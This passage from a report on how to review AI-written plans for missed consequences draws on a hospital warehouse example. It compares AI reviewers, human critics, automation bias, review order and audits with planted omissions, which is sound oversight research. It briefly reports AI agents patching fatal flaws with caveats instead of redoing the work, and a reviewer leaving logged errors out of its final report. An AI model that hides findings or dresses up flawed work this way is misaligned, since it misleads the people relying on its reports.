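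The reviewer would then check the plan against that list, and the wording of the question can affect what the reviewer catches. In Fox and colleagues' test, the rule for critical facts caught none of the 57 omissions in which another part of the note repeated the deleted fact. Similarly, a warehouse plan might mention the clinics' emergency stock when describing the current storerooms, and a reviewer could mark the stock as covered even though those storerooms are about to close. It is safer to ask which part of the plan provides the stock after the change.

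The hospital should still keep an ordinary reviewer. A false statement doesn't remove anything from the list, so the coverage score from the more elaborate version of the two-step method ranked only 66% of the added or altered notes correctly, compared with 94% for the best ordinary set-up.

### Checks that don't depend on a reviewer's memory

Some checks can reveal a consequence that no model identified, because they use information from outside the models. It is hard to say how well these checks would work on AI-written plans in general, but their strengths and weaknesses are clear in the hospital's case.

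A checklist from past failures takes the least work, but it may miss the lost supply. The hospital group's incident reports might contain no shortage caused by a closed road, because the local storerooms have always prevented one. This kind of checklist works poorly when a plan removes a safeguard, since a safeguard that works leaves few failures on record. Reports of near misses, or of failures at hospitals that have already closed their storerooms, would be more useful.

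The group could instead compare the plan with records of how the storerooms are used now. The withdrawal log might show that the rural clinics took medicines from the local storeroom on eleven days in the past five years when no van arrived. If the group asked what would replace each type of withdrawal, it would discover the lost supply, even if nobody had thought about roads. The check fails if staff took medicines without recording why, or if no emergency happened during the years the log covers.

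An AI system can help with this comparison, preferably by writing a program that applies a rule to every site. Chen and colleagues asked models either to list the words that satisfied a rule or to write the rule as a short program. A mid-sized Qwen model scored 0.475 out of 1 for its lists and 0.999 for its programs. Newer models with time to reason could also make nearly complete lists. The hospital would have to supply its own rule, though, as the researchers did in these tests.

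Simulation works if the road closures come from real data. Suppose each clinic keeps one day's supply under the new plan, and the road was closed for three consecutive days last January. A simulation that replays those days would show the clinics without medicine for two of them. If the simulation used only an average delivery time of forty minutes, the van would arrive every day and the plan would look safe.

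A trial run can miss the problem by luck. If the road closes three times a year at random, a four-week trial has about a 21% chance of including a closure. If snow causes most of the closures, a trial in June has almost no chance of including one. The managers can improve the odds by removing things the plan depends on, one at a time, such as the van, the warehouse refrigeration or the ordering system. Cancelling a day's deliveries would show which clinics run short when deliveries stop for any reason. The old storerooms should stay stocked during the trial so that no patient is at risk.

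The comparison with storeroom records is the best of these checks to do first because it costs little, puts nobody at risk and can be finished before the managers approve the plan. A simulation with real road data and a trial with cancelled deliveries would also reveal the lost supply.

### Why a test result shouldn't count as one vote

If the hospital has a panel of AI reviewers, the managers must also decide how to combine the result of a simulation or test with the panel's verdict. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, treated a test as a voter. Seven AI judges from different companies voted on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, without running them. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. The full set of tests determined whether the program was really correct.

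The test result barely changed the panel's measured independence. The effective number of votes fell from 2.61 to 2.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

The arithmetic of majority voting explains where the improvement came from. Let k be an odd number of judges and s the number who vote "correct". Replacing one vote changes s by at most one, so it can change the majority only if the original result was one vote away from flipping:

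|2s − k| = 1

Replacing one of seven judges' votes with a test result can change the decision only when the vote is split 4–3. A 5–2 vote can become 4–3 at most, which leaves the same side with a majority. In Shu's data, 16.2% of the votes were split 4–3. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on those programs and did not change on the rest. In one of these votes, the panel rejected a correct formula after one judge produced its own mistaken derivation, and the test result reversed the decision.

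The effective number of votes is an average over all the programs, so it can hide an improvement confined to a few of them. But the improvement doesn't prove that the test's errors were independent of the judges' errors. Shu compared the test with artificial signals that were equally accurate but erred at random, and these raised accuracy on the close votes by an average of 14.6 points, more than the real test did. The real test was also less accurate on the programs that split the judges.

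Replacing one vote with a test result can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or wider, and 370 of the original panel's 569 errors came from such votes. In this experiment, failing even one test proved that a program was faulty, yet six approving judges would still have outvoted the test. The test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, more often than any version of the panel that Shu tried.

Suppose all seven of the hospital's reviewers approve the warehouse plan, and a simulation then shows a rural clinic going two days without adrenaline. If the simulation's result replaces one reviewer's vote, the plan still passes 6–1. The managers should instead add the result to the pooled findings, which need no majority, and withhold approval until someone has fixed the problem or shown that the simulation is wrong.

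### When an AI system writes the check

A simulation or checklist can have the same blind spot as the plan if the same model writes it. A planner that doesn't consider road closures may build a simulation in which the van always arrives. The managers would then see a successful test and mistake it for independent evidence, although it only repeats the planner's assumption that the roads are open.

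In a study by Chen and colleagues, a mid-sized Qwen model wrote 164 sets of software tests from descriptions of what each program should do. In 70% of the sets, the tests ran properly but rejected a solution known to be correct, because the model had worked out the wrong expected results. When the researchers replaced those results with the output of the correct solution, the share of usable sets rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired tests still caught about 95% of the faulty programs, so the model had mostly chosen good cases to test.

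The errors made the tests too strict, so this experiment doesn't show an AI-written test letting the planner's own mistake through. Still, it supports dividing the work. An AI system can build the hospital's simulation, but the road closures should come from the highway authority and the stock levels from the pharmacy's records.

The managers can also try the simulation on a known event before they rely on it. When Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a known correct solution, the share of correct programs that the Qwen models' tests wrongly rejected fell from 58–81% to about 5% or less. The hospital's managers could use last January's closure, which happened under the old arrangement. If the log shows the clinics drawing on the local storeroom that week and the simulation shows normal deliveries, the simulation leaves out the road. The simulation could pass this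 check and still leave out road flooding that a nurse knows about but nobody has ever recorded.

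## Adding human critics

A human critic is a person who checks the plan for flaws, with or without AI help. The simplest reason to add one is that some people know things no model has been told. For example, a clinic nurse might know that the road floods every spring.

### Why people might miss different things

The nurse also has a stake in the outcome. If the road closes, the nurse will have no adrenaline for a patient, which is a good reason to think hard about a closure. A stake can also distort a review. The staff who run the local storerooms may predict shortages partly because they want to keep their jobs. Their objections are still worth checking, because they could be right about the road even if their motive is selfish.

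People may also make mistakes for different reasons than models do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this argument about doctors and language models. It cites a survey of 6,695 physicians that linked burnout and fatigue to major errors, and research showing that doctors overweight diagnoses they have seen recently. Models don't get tired, but they invent facts, and their accuracy can depend on the order in which clinical information appears. Because the causes differ, doctors and models might make mistakes on different cases.

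Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often doctor and model are wrong on the same cases, rather than assume that their errors differ. They illustrate this with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The doctor alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 7, so shared errors are about twice as common as expected by chance. As an example limit, they suggest rejecting any pair whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the chance level, which would rule out this one.

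That limit seems too strict. The model is wrong on 75 cases, and the doctor is right on 60 of those, so the doctor's conditional miss rate is only 20%. Many managers would be glad to have such a critic. Amoei and colleagues also calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because so few shared errors leave the result too uncertain.

### Why people might miss the same things

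Models can inherit human oversights from their training text, so a manager who studied the same logistics textbooks may also overlook the closed road. Amoei and colleagues point to the same risk in medicine, where a model may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

Some cases are hard for both people and AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a breast-cancer screening study in which lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. People also fail on the same cases as each other, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers did. Shared training doesn't necessarily make this worse, since *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found no such effect among human forecasters.

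A human critic may not be able to follow the plan. A person can manage forty pages about a warehouse, but an AI planner could also produce a delivery schedule with thousands of entries and the software to run it. Few nurses could review that, and a busy manager might approve it after reading the first page. Even experts who can follow a document overlook many omissions, as the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did.

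### Human and AI judges of the same sentences

The most direct comparison of shared errors among people and among models comes from Kohli, who calculated the effective number of votes for both on three language datasets:

| Dataset | Nine AI judges | Ten simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The extra person explains little of the difference. By the formula for effective votes, the human figures imply an average φ of 0.08 to 0.16 between pairs of people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between pairs of AI judges. Nine people with those correlations would still provide 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes.

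However, the comparison can't detect errors that most people share, because the same crowd's majority set the correct label. Suppose 80 out of 100 people wrongly believe that the rural clinics have their own reserve of adrenaline. The majority rule then labels "They have a reserve" as correct and counts the 20 people who correctly disagree as wrong. If all nine AI judges also disagree, the rule counts them all as wrong too, which adds to the apparent overlap among the models' errors.

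The ten people are also simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of annotators' labels, so no person has consistent habits from one item to the next. Two real colleagues who had learned the same wrong rule would repeatedly make the same mistake, but random drawing removes that pattern. The only correlation left comes from some items dividing people more than others.

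The result is still useful because it shows that AI judges depart from common human opinion in very similar ways, while individual people depart from it in more varied ways. But a hospital that wants to know whether a nurse will catch what an AI planner missed needs evidence about documents with real flaws.

### What scientists and AI reviewers each noticed

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

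Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% passed all three tests at the highest level, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. The best human reviewers were more often correct (92.3% compared with 86.2%), but more of their points were minor. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. This limit may have raised the AI reviewers' averages by giving them a reason to leave out weak points, though the researchers consider it a handicap.

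To measure overlap, the researchers compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and counted a pair as a match if both were about the same fault in the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs matched when both reviewers were AI systems, 3% when both were human, and 5% when one was human and the other AI.

The sevenfold gap between 21% and 3% exaggerates how much more the AI reviewers repeated one another, because human reviews were longer and longer lists contain more pairs that have no reason to match. An average AI review had 4.2 criticisms, so a criticism by one AI system had about 0.9 matches in another's review (21% of 4.2). An average human review had 8.8, so a criticism by one person had about 0.3 matches in another person's review. By this rough measure, the AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as much as people did. Some of that repetition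 may come from the AI reviewers' identical instructions, whereas journals often choose human reviewers for their different expertise.

These figures are closer to what a manager needs to know:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| One person's criticisms that another person also made | 25.8% |
| One person's criticisms that one AI reviewer also made | 27.1% |
| Human criticisms that at least one of three AI reviewers also made | 46.3% |
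| Human criticisms passing all three tests that at least one of three AI reviewers also made | 59.2% |
| AI criticisms that no human reviewer made | 26.0% |

Three AI reviewers together missed 41% of the best human criticisms. The human reviewers missed about a quarter of the criticisms the AI systems raised. Of those AI-only criticisms, 82% were correct and 48% passed all three tests. Adding human reviewers to an AI panel, or AI reviewers to a human panel, would have contributed criticisms the panel missed.

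Part of the 41% probably comes from the limit of five criticisms. On a benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from their data, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the best human criticisms when limited to five points and 42% when limited to fifteen. Longer lists would presumably have included more of the human points in the main study. On the other hand, the study can't count flaws that every reviewer, human or AI, overlooked. It also can't show what people would catch in an AI system's own work, because people wrote the papers.

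The scientists' comments suggest how people and AI reviewers could divide the work. They complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know each field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but an expert explained that CERN keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. A hospital pharmacist could quickly dismiss a similar objection to the warehouse plan.

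People can also correct AI reviewers that wrongly say a paper left something out. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias, although the paper gave an equation to correct it. The scientists made 37 complaints about such errors, which the researchers attribute to AI reviewers losing track of details across long documents.

The AI reviewers did work that people tend to skip. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. If a plan includes a large spreadsheet or program, an AI may be the only reviewer that reads all of it.

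Nguyen and colleagues found a similar division in 70 machine-learning papers. They compared the paragraphs flagged in the official human reviews with those flagged by three AI review systems combined. The average paper had 7.2 paragraphs flagged by both sides, 9.0 flagged only by people, and 14.7 flagged only by the AI systems, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.23. The AI systems therefore flagged 44% of the paragraphs that people did.

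People and the AI systems also commented on different things. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about particular claims, experiments and equations. The warehouse plan's loss of the clinics' emergency supply is more like a problem with a whole paper, because no single sentence in the plan is wrong.

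The software may partly explain this contrast. One of the three systems, OpenAIReview, checks a paper passage by passage against a fixed list of possible faults, which makes local problems easier to find. An AI reviewer told to consider the plan as a whole might do better. The overlap figure is also imprecise, because two reviewers can flag the same paragraph for different reasons, and nobody checked which comments were right.

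### Deciding which flaws matter

A human critic can be valuable even if an AI reviewer has already found the flaw. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper of its own. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

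The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews contained a counterpart to every central human criticism in the researchers' comparison. For example, one human expert complained that the personality traits in an experiment "appear hand-picked", and the AI review also called them hand-picked.

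In these two cases, the AI reviewer mostly didn't share the agents' blind spots. But it listed fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again with better data. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. A hospital planner that responded this way to an objection about the closed road might add the sentence "Deliveries may be subject to weather" and leave the clinics without a reserve.

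The human experts made the order of importance clear. They were well placed to do this because they had spent months on the same questions, and few plans will have such critics. They also knew that AI agents had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognized bad research or would have rejected any paper.

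Older models were poor at such overall judgments. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models score 165 conference papers out of 10. The models' average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, while human reviewers averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Newer systems seem better. Nguyen and colleagues paired highly regarded papers with weak ones, and their best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. A manager can therefore ask an AI reviewer to rank its findings, but it is safer for someone who knows the clinics to read the whole list than only the top five.

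### Combining human and AI diagnoses

Medicine provides the largest tests of mixed groups, because doctors and models can diagnose the same written cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,133 cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* and found that groups combining people and models were the most accurate. According to Amoei and colleagues, the errors of a person and a model differed more than those of two models. This supports adding a person to an AI panel, but the doctors and models were all given a case description, whereas a planner may omit a fact that nobody has recorded.

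Mixed groups do less well when people see the AI's answer before giving their final one. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which teams of clinicians and language models didn't reliably beat the better of the two working alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the right diagnosis was in the top three 37.2% of the time for doctors without AI help, 57.5% for doctors with it, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The doctors evidently rejected or ignored a lot of good advice.

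An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The reviewers seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, which is useful but wouldn't reveal a consequence the model had missed.

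The nephrology result is a reason not to give a human critic a veto over the AI reviewer's findings. If the AI reviewer flags the road closure and the manager thinks it unlikely, the finding should stay on the list until someone has checked the road. The same should apply if the nurse raises the closure and the AI reviewer rates it unlikely.

### Combining human and AI forecasts

Forecasting is probably the closest thing to a measured test of how well someone foresees a plan's consequences, because a forecaster has to judge what will happen and can later be proved wrong. But as in other tests, someone else supplies the question, so the results can't show who would have thought to ask about the road.

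Many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best groups combined models that were both accurate and different from one another. As with reviewers, a weaker forecaster can add more than a stronger but redundant one, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

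The arithmetic shows how a fairly poor human forecaster could help. Suppose an AI system estimates how many delivery days the clinics will lose each year, with a typical error of 10 days and no tendency to guess too high or too low. The managers can average its estimate with a second one. If the two errors have standard deviations s and t and a correlation r, then:

typical error of the average = ½√(s² + t² + 2rst)

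A second AI system is equally accurate, and its errors correlate with the first system's at 0.77, the average among the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Averaging the two AI estimates gives a typical error of 9.4 days. A local driver is less accurate, with a typical error of 13 days, but suppose the driver's errors correlate with the first AI system's at only 0.2. Averaging the driver's estimate with that system's gives a typical error of 9.0 days. The driver would improve the estimate more than the second AI system would, although this result depends on the assumed correlation of 0.2.

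Experiments with human-AI teams suggest that it matters which people are on them. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 26 teams of three people, twelve without AI and fourteen with access to one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. It concludes that the people's own abilities, not the models' benchmark scores, predicted how well the teams with AI did. With only fourteen teams spread across four models, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a better model.

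*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) also cites research in which advice from an AI system improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests how this could happen on a large scale, since many people may privately consult the same authoritative source. If five managers each ask the planner's model about the warehouse, they will look like five critics but may all list the same problems.

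### How human critics lose their independence

A person can lose independence from the AI systems without noticing, most easily by reading the AI summary before the plan, as the hospital managers did. The reader assumes that the subjects in the summary are the ones that matter and checks those carefully. A list of issues from an AI reviewer can have the same effect, because a manager who has dealt with all twelve issues may feel that the review is finished.

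A critic can also ask the planner's model to draft the critique. If the nurse types "What is wrong with this plan?" and edits the answer, the critique starts from the model's list, even though it has a human's name on it. Asking the model to tidy up notes the nurse has already written is less risky, provided the nurse checks that no points are missing.

Trials in medicine show that automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, can strongly affect experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

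| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI system and chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the errors were not necessarily on unusually hard mammograms.

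Training may not keep people from being misled by wrong AI recommendations. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap could come from cases that were hard for both the clinicians and the AI.

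Other trials found less harm. In the nephrology trial, doctors rarely gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in real consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from other physicians' notes, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot's text wholesale. That trial is closer to ordinary practice than the mammogram experiment, but similar notes don't show what the physicians would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

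All these experiments concern suggestions that a person can accept or reject. An AI summary that doesn't mention the clinics gives the manager nothing to reject, so omissions could affect people more than wrong suggestions do. None of the experiments tested this.

A simple calculation shows how much could be at risk. Let m be the share of the AI systems' misses that a critic working alone would also miss, and let a be the share of reviews in which the critic treats the AI's list as complete. Then:

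conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a)m

If a nurse working alone would miss 60% of what the AI systems missed, and treats their list as complete half the time, the nurse's miss rate rises to 80% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). The nurse's chance of noticing the closed road falls from 40% to 20%. With five such critics working separately, the chance that at least one notices it falls from 92% to 67%. It would fall further if they tended to trust the same lists.

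### Who should go first

The managers can ask people to review the plan before the AI systems, after them, or at the same time. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these orders in a randomized trial with 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. Others answered first, using ordinary medical references, and revised their answers after seeing the AI's response.

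Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, they scored 75%. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. It was also faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though this difference could also be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and unlikely to be due to chance.

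The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so on average the physicians gained by following it. A human critic of an AI-written plan adds protection only by catching consequences that the AI systems missed, and following the AI doesn't help with those. So even if letting the AI go first raises the average score, it could reduce the number of these consequences that people catch.

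Going first doesn't fully protect a person's contribution either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then read the AI's suggestions. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors, depending on the physician, and every specialist benefited overall, but they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. In plan review, the nurse might write down the closed road, then cross out the note after reading a confident AI review that doesn't mention the closure.

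Everett and colleagues also found the reverse effect in their trial, with physicians influencing the AI. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't, according to Amoei and colleagues. A physician could easily have mistaken that agreement for confirmation.

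That problem is easy to avoid. The hospital can run the AI review in a session that doesn't contain the nurse's notes, and keep the AI review from the nurse until the notes are finished. Someone then merges the two lists. The three orders compare as follows:

| Order of work | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Quickest, and the person can build on the AI's findings | The person may overlook whatever the AI overlooked |
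| Person first, with notes shown to the AI | The person's own view is on record | Takes longer, and the AI may repeat the person's list |
| Separate reviews, then merged | Neither list can influence the other | The person works without help, and someone has to merge the lists |

Separate reviews are the best choice for finding omissions, because a human critic is most useful for finding what the AI systems missed. These reviews also take the most staff time. Reading forty pages may take an hour or two, compared with a few minutes for a one-page summary.

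The hospital can save much of that time by not asking everyone to read the whole plan. A manager could phone the nurse, explain that the local storeroom will close and a van will come every day, and ask what the clinic would do if the van didn't come one day. The call might take ten minutes. It also works when the plan is too complicated for the nurse to follow, because the nurse only has to understand what will change at the clinic. But whoever prepares the call has to describe the change correctly. If the planner's model writes the description and leaves out the storeroom, the nurse will have no reason to object.

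Each human critic should get different questions, based on what they know. A driver knows which roads close and a pharmacist knows which drugs can't wait, but three managers from the same office may know much the same things. In forecasting experiments covered by the survey of AI agents, forecasters herded less when each got different evidence than when they all got the same evidence.

Once the lists are merged, the AI reviewer can help the people work out the details, such as how long each clinic's stock would last. If the nurse and the AI reviewer disagree, neither should automatically defer to the other. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to an independent second clinician. For the warehouse plan, the managers could ask another clinic on the same road or look at the withdrawal log.

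People may also come to rely on the AI systems, especially after a long run of good reviews. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to keep measuring how many of each other's errors people and models catch, and to repeat the full audit whenever the model changes. Hospitals can keep a simpler record of how many confirmed problems only a human critic reported. If that number drops soon after the staff get a better AI reviewer, managers should find out whether the new reviewer is catching those problems or the staff have stopped looking for them.

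## Testing the review with planted omissions

The hospital group can test its planner, reviewers and human critics together on plans whose consequences people already know. The most useful result is the conditional miss rate for the whole arrangement, which is the share of the planner's misses that nobody reports to the managers.

### Running the test

Staff start with past decisions, such as a change of supplier or the closure of a laboratory. For each one, they use incident reports, complaints and interviews to list the consequences that mattered. The planner then gets the goal and the facts available at the time, and writes a plan without help. Recent internal decisions work better than famous ones, because the outcome of a famous decision may be in the model's training data.

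Two people who know the case compare the plan with the list. They cross out any consequence that no longer applies, since the planner may have solved the problem differently from the hospital. Every remaining consequence that the plan doesn't mention is a natural miss.

Staff can then test the review with planted omissions, which are known consequences or facts that a tester has removed from a document. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a design that would also suit plans. They kept one copy of each scientific paper unchanged and made three more with four planted errors each. Across those three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. The hospital could grade its omissions by harm, from a late delivery of bandages to a clinic without adrenaline. The tester has to remove every passage that covers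 the consequence, or the plan will still deal with it.

Each reviewer and critic examines the plans separately, as in ordinary work. No person should see two versions of the same plan, because the difference would reveal the omission. Critics who remember the real decision can help write the list of consequences, but they can't take the test.

The test should count only findings that reach the managers. When *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, the best system found 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

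Suppose the planner misses 50 known consequences. The AI reviewer misses 28 of them, a nurse misses 30, and both miss 18. The conditional miss rate is 56% for the reviewer, 60% for the nurse and 36% for the two together. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 17, so the nurse catches nearly as many of the AI reviewer's misses as an independent critic would.

### Natural misses and planted ones

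Planted omissions are easier to collect than natural misses, but they can make a reviewer look much better than it is. A tester can only remove what the planner put in the plan, so every planted omission is a consequence the planner noticed.

In the earlier example with a φ of 0.4, the reviewer missed 68% of the consequences the planner had missed but fewer than 15% of the other consequences. A test with planted omissions would use only those other consequences, so it would give a miss rate of about 15%.

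A tester who invents flaws instead of deleting text has a similar problem, because the test covers only flaws the tester can think of.

Planted omissions are still useful as a baseline. If a reviewer misses 20% of the planted omissions and 60% of the natural ones, it may share the planner's blind spots, or the natural omissions may be harder for any reviewer to catch. Testing an unrelated reviewer can help show which. If that reviewer misses 25% of the planted omissions and 30% of the natural ones, shared blind spots are the more likely explanation. Planted omissions also let the hospital test whether a reviewer catches dangerous gaps that the planner rarely leaves.

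### How many misses the test needs

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer misses x of the planner's n misses, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage, gives this 95% interval:

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

| Planner misses in the test | Interval if the reviewer misses half | Interval if the reviewer misses a fifth |
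|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 15% to 26% |

Twenty planner misses are enough to identify a very poor reviewer. If the reviewer also misses 18 of them, the interval for its miss rate is 70% to 97%. But if it misses 10, it could plausibly be a reviewer that catches most of the planner's misses or one that catches fewer than a third. Fifty planner misses are a reasonable target for choosing a reviewer. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

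If each plan has 20 known consequences and the planner misses 10% of them, the hospital needs 25 plans to collect 50 misses and 100 plans to collect 200. Few hospitals have 100 suitable plans, so several could pool their cases.

These intervals treat every miss as independent evidence. Running a reviewer three times on 20 misses produces 60 results but still only 20 misses. For the same reason, Alharbi grouped all the results for each planted error together. Misses in one plan may also resemble one another. If 50 misses come from ten plans with five each, and results within a plan have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as 28 independent misses. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no clustering within papers, but misses could easily cluster in a plan with one unfamiliar topic. A safe approach is to calculate the interval by resampling whole plans, as that study did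 with whole papers.

### Who writes the flaws and scores the answers

A model related to the planner shouldn't write the planted omissions. It would probably choose to omit consequences that it considers important, and a related reviewer would look for the same ones. The test would never include consequences that neither model would think of.

The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues found no obvious advantage for a model that reviews flaws it wrote itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in one set of papers. As a reviewer with a one-sentence prompt, it found only 11% of those errors, and 12% of the errors that a Claude model had planted in another set. But both models worked from a catalogue of 33 kinds of error, so they had much less freedom than a model that has to decide for itself what to leave out of a warehouse plan.

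Scoring is fairly safe to automate when the judge has a written description of each flaw and only has to decide whether the review mentions it. On this task, the audit's three judge models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, and didn't favor reviewers from their own model families. When a similar panel had to decide whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was correct, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. When judging correctness, a model related to the planner could dismiss a correct finding about the closed road as a false alarm, so people should decide whether unexpected findings are real.

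People should also check some of the matches, because AI judges can be too generous. One of the audit's authors scored 132 decisions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the judges on 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the author thought the reviewer had missed. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) found that an automatic matcher often made mistakes when one comment was broader than the other.

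### The November 2026 audit

In an audit from November 2026, Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve AI review systems on papers with planted errors. They planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the systems' training data ended. The errors affected citations, numbers, mathematics, or the general text and logic.

In astrophysics, the best system was Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, which combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations. It found 71% of the errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, finding 81%. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

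Two specialized reviewers found very few of the errors. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and only 1.7% of those in machine learning. The PaperAudit-Bench detector found 2.3% and 2.8%. Both models are small, which may explain much of the result. A hospital that bought a "plan review" model because of its name or training could waste a lot of money on one that finds very little, but even a test with 20 planted omissions would probably reveal the problem.

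More severe errors were usually easier to find. These are the average detection rates for the other systems:

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Astrophysics: numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Astrophysics: general | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| Machine learning: citations | 22% | 31% | 52% |
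| Machine learning: numbers | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Machine learning: general | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The general errors don't fit the pattern because the "subtle" ones included typos, which are easy to see but do little harm, while the "clear" ones included references to evidence that didn't exist. The clinics' lost supply is harmful but hard to see, so a hospital that grades omissions by harm shouldn't assume that reviewers will find the worst ones first.

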